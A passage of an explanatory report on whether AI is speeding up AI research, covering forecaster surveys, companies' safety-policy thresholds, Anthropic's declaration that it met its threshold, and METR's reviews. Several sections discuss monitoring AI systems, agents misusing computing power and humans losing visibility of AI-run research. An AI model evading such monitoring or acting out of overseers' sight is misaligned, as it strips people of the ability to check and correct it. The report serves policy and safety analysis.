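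**Diminishing returns** could weaken the third stage. If AI's contribution to labour levelled off, progress would fall back towards its old rate as discoveries became harder. Davidson sees some evidence against this, because part of the speed-up in late 2025 seems to have come from progress getting easier rather than from more research effort. Anyone who denies that AI caused the acceleration has to give even more weight to this explanation, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster. But the easier progress may have been a one-off gain, like the arrival of reasoning models.

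**Benchmark tuning** is a separate concern, because the models may have improved less than their scores. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model that predates METR's assessment, suggested that Anthropic might optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores on the index. A constant amount of tuning would raise the scores without changing how fast they grow, so tuning could explain the acceleration only if it has increased since October 2025. This is possible, and the comparison with other developers doesn't rule it out. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated (the best models solve most of the problems), which makes further gains harder to measure.

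Even real gains on these benchmarks may not be enough to keep the loop going. If people still have to choose every research direction because models have weaker judgment, those decisions could become the slowest part of the process.

Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion "could still go either way", which seems about right. A single doubling is good evidence that AI can speed up research, but a compounding effect should produce further increases in the pace, and METR has not yet had time to observe them.

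### What forecasters expected

Experts disagreed about this before METR's assessment. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Respondents estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.

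Much of this disagreement was about what AI would be able to do. When the forecasters imagined AI beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at the day-long problems in RE-Bench, since many already expected that to happen by 2027.

The twofold speed-up METR found at one company doesn't meet the survey's definition, which uses an older baseline and a longer period. The speed-up was still larger than some specialists had expected. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

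The groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when participants assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such extremes. The survey had only 18 participants, so it is better evidence of where people disagree than of how likely these events are.

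Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position closer to the superforecasters' in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. A hospital or a ministry may take years to reorganise its work around a new system, however good the system is.

This argument is less convincing inside an AI company, which can give a new model to its own researchers without waiting for customers or regulators. Managers still have to divide up the chips and decide which results to trust, so organisational limits remain, but they are probably weaker than in the rest of the economy. Slow adoption elsewhere also offers little protection against someone who steals a model.

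## How have companies turned the concern into thresholds, and have these been crossed?

By December 2025, twelve AI developers had published safety policies, and six of those policies covered automated AI research. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its policy doesn't require it to slow down as a result.

### Where the policies came from

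METR introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies, and four more joined later.

METR's first comparison of the policies, in August 2024, covered those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The December 2025 edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), adds Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR looked for nine elements:

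| Element | Policies with it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Accountability, such as outside or board oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |

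All twelve companies explain how they will update their policies, but four give no conditions for halting development.

Six companies have policies that cover automated AI research: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta and G42 also have capability thresholds, but only for weapons and cyberattacks.

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk, though each company still chooses its own.

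### What the thresholds measure

The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which could come well before full automation. Anthropic compares the pace at which AI capabilities are improving with two baseline rates, and the pace has to be at least double the higher one:

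current or expected rate ≥ 2 × max(rate expected without AI, fastest sustained rate without AI)

"Without AI" here means without significant AI contributions to the research, and "sustained" means over at least three generations of models. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A company moving at double speed would therefore gain about 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

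It must also be plausible that automation, rather than hiring or extra computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling. And the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the 2025 version that METR compared, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be if, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement took a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

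The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for models that have made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and another for models that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

These thresholds could give warnings at very different times. OpenAI's High level covers help given to individual researchers, which a model could provide long before the pace of progress doubled. Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially", so it has more room to decide when its first level applies.

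### What happens when a company crosses one

OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches its High threshold until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This requirement fits METR's argument that models can be dangerous before release. METR counts Google DeepMind among the companies that have conditions for halting both deployment and development.

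Anthropic plans to do the following at its threshold:

- complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems;
- systematically test Claude's behaviour and tendencies, partly by examining the model's internal workings;
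- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- report on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert.

Anthropic also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry. A developer should be able to argue strongly that even a hostile state or its own chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals of their own. Anthropic writes of these measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

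Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, an Anthropic employee replies that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

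Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead in building a model that crosses the threshold, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The first condition seems unlikely to be met while OpenAI and Google are close behind, and the second depends on competitors doing better than Anthropic says it can promise to do itself. These promises will therefore probably have little effect, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

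### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Besides its other objections to Anthropic's staff survey, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

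Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. The absence of such reports would be much weaker evidence if a model were used only inside a company. METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned corrections to the report, but in the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it still did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion.

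The question was closer by Anthropic's next risk report, published in August and covering its models as of July 15. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

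METR saw the unredacted report and published its review on November 5. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

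This case is close enough that the choice of baseline can decide whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025. If that faster pace counts as sustained progress without much help from AI, it becomes the rate that Anthropic has to double, and the threshold is further away than it would be with a slower period as the baseline.

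Anthropic's position then changed quickly in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public:

1. On October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
2. On November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past. In this version it also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
3. On November 10, it wrote that it had determined that "we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

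The third version also omits an earlier sentence in which Anthropic said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. But a day before that filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects but has not yet observed.

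Anthropic has crossed its threshold by its own account. Outsiders can't check this judgment, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic says it is still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports will follow.

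Anthropic finished one of the planned safeguards before the declaration. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on October 6 it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal was to match or beat all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding such weaknesses. The system helps against misuse by customers but does little about AI systems conducting research that nobody follows. The logging plan addresses that danger more directly. Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes on more of its work.

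### Companies judge themselves

Anthropic wrote the threshold, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report. The company has revised the policy four times since rewriting it in February 2026, and two of those revisions, in April and July, changed the threshold for automated research.

The July revision made the threshold harder to meet in one respect. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI did so much of the research that progress would collapse without it, but the overall pace stayed constant because ideas were also getting harder to find. Its reason was that the threshold is supposed to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a constant pace might simply continue. This is a reasonable definition of self-improvement, but people at such a company could still lose track of what their AI systems were doing,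 which is one of the dangers that led METR to focus on automated research.

The revision took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report. There is no sign that Anthropic changed the definition to avoid crossing the threshold, and it declared the threshold met four months later. Still, a company that can change the definition just before applying it is poorly placed to judge whether it has crossed the threshold.

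Anthropic also has a commercial interest in automated research. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also reads the filing as a refusal to slow down alone, though Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic declared early that it had reached the threshold, which counts in its favour because a company in that position might be expected to deny this for as long as possible. But the declaration had few consequences for Anthropic, since it had already given up the commitment that would have attached serious consequences to crossing the threshold.

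### Earlier warnings

METR objected in May that a threshold set at full automation would miss any acceleration that came before it. Anthropic's doubling test is meant to catch some of that acceleration, but it could still do so late. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes roughly ten times the research labour, so AI could be doing most of a company's research before the company met the test. Benchmark scores also lag, because they rise only after the research behind a new model is finished. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible.

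The April 2025 paper *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* proposes two thresholds that distinguish reliance on AI from runaway progress. The proposal came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government policy.

Threshold One is the point at which AI agents automate most internal research and engineering. A company reaches it when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, and it should be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power.

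**Threshold Two** is the point at which AI agents can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities, such as the ability to kill tens of millions of people. "Rapidly" means within about a year, with only a handful of people helping and less than 100 times the computing power used to train the leading models. By then, the developer should have security that can stop even very well-resourced thieves, and should be promptly telling its government about new catastrophic risks. According to the paper, AI agents may never reach this threshold.

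Anthropic has probably passed Threshold One already. Laying off half the staff would remove at most about half of the company's research labour, so AI agents meet the threshold once they more than double what the staff can do. Kwa's estimate, based on Anthropic's code output, is above that level, and Cotra's is far above it. Both estimates are uncertain, but they would have to be badly wrong to change this conclusion.

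Threshold One would also cover the case that Anthropic excluded in July, since it depends on how much a company relies on AI and not on whether progress is speeding up. The threshold's weakness is that no company will take its agents away to measure the loss. METR had trouble finding developers willing to give up AI even for single tasks.

The paper describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so they are not binding. It also warns that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Anthropic declared its own threshold met 19 months after the paper was published.

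### How independent is METR?

METR is the main outside check on Anthropic's judgment, and it can review the company's work only with Anthropic's permission. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review, which covered another part of the August report, and to redact any of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor edits after hearing from Anthropic but changed none of their conclusions, and they expected different terms in future.

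The terms for the November work were better. Despite the redactions, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR's main protections are this freedom, its right to say when material has been redacted, and its refusal to take funding from AI companies. They make it hard for a company to change METR's conclusions without anyone noticing, but they don't make it hard to hide the evidence behind those conclusions.

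A company can also decline to take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all joined a pilot exercise on the risks of AI agents inside their companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

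Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can also request a review at any time. It did not request one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should for the next one.

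That report is due by February 2027. Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming any model that crosses it, so the company could argue that the compulsory review doesn't yet apply.
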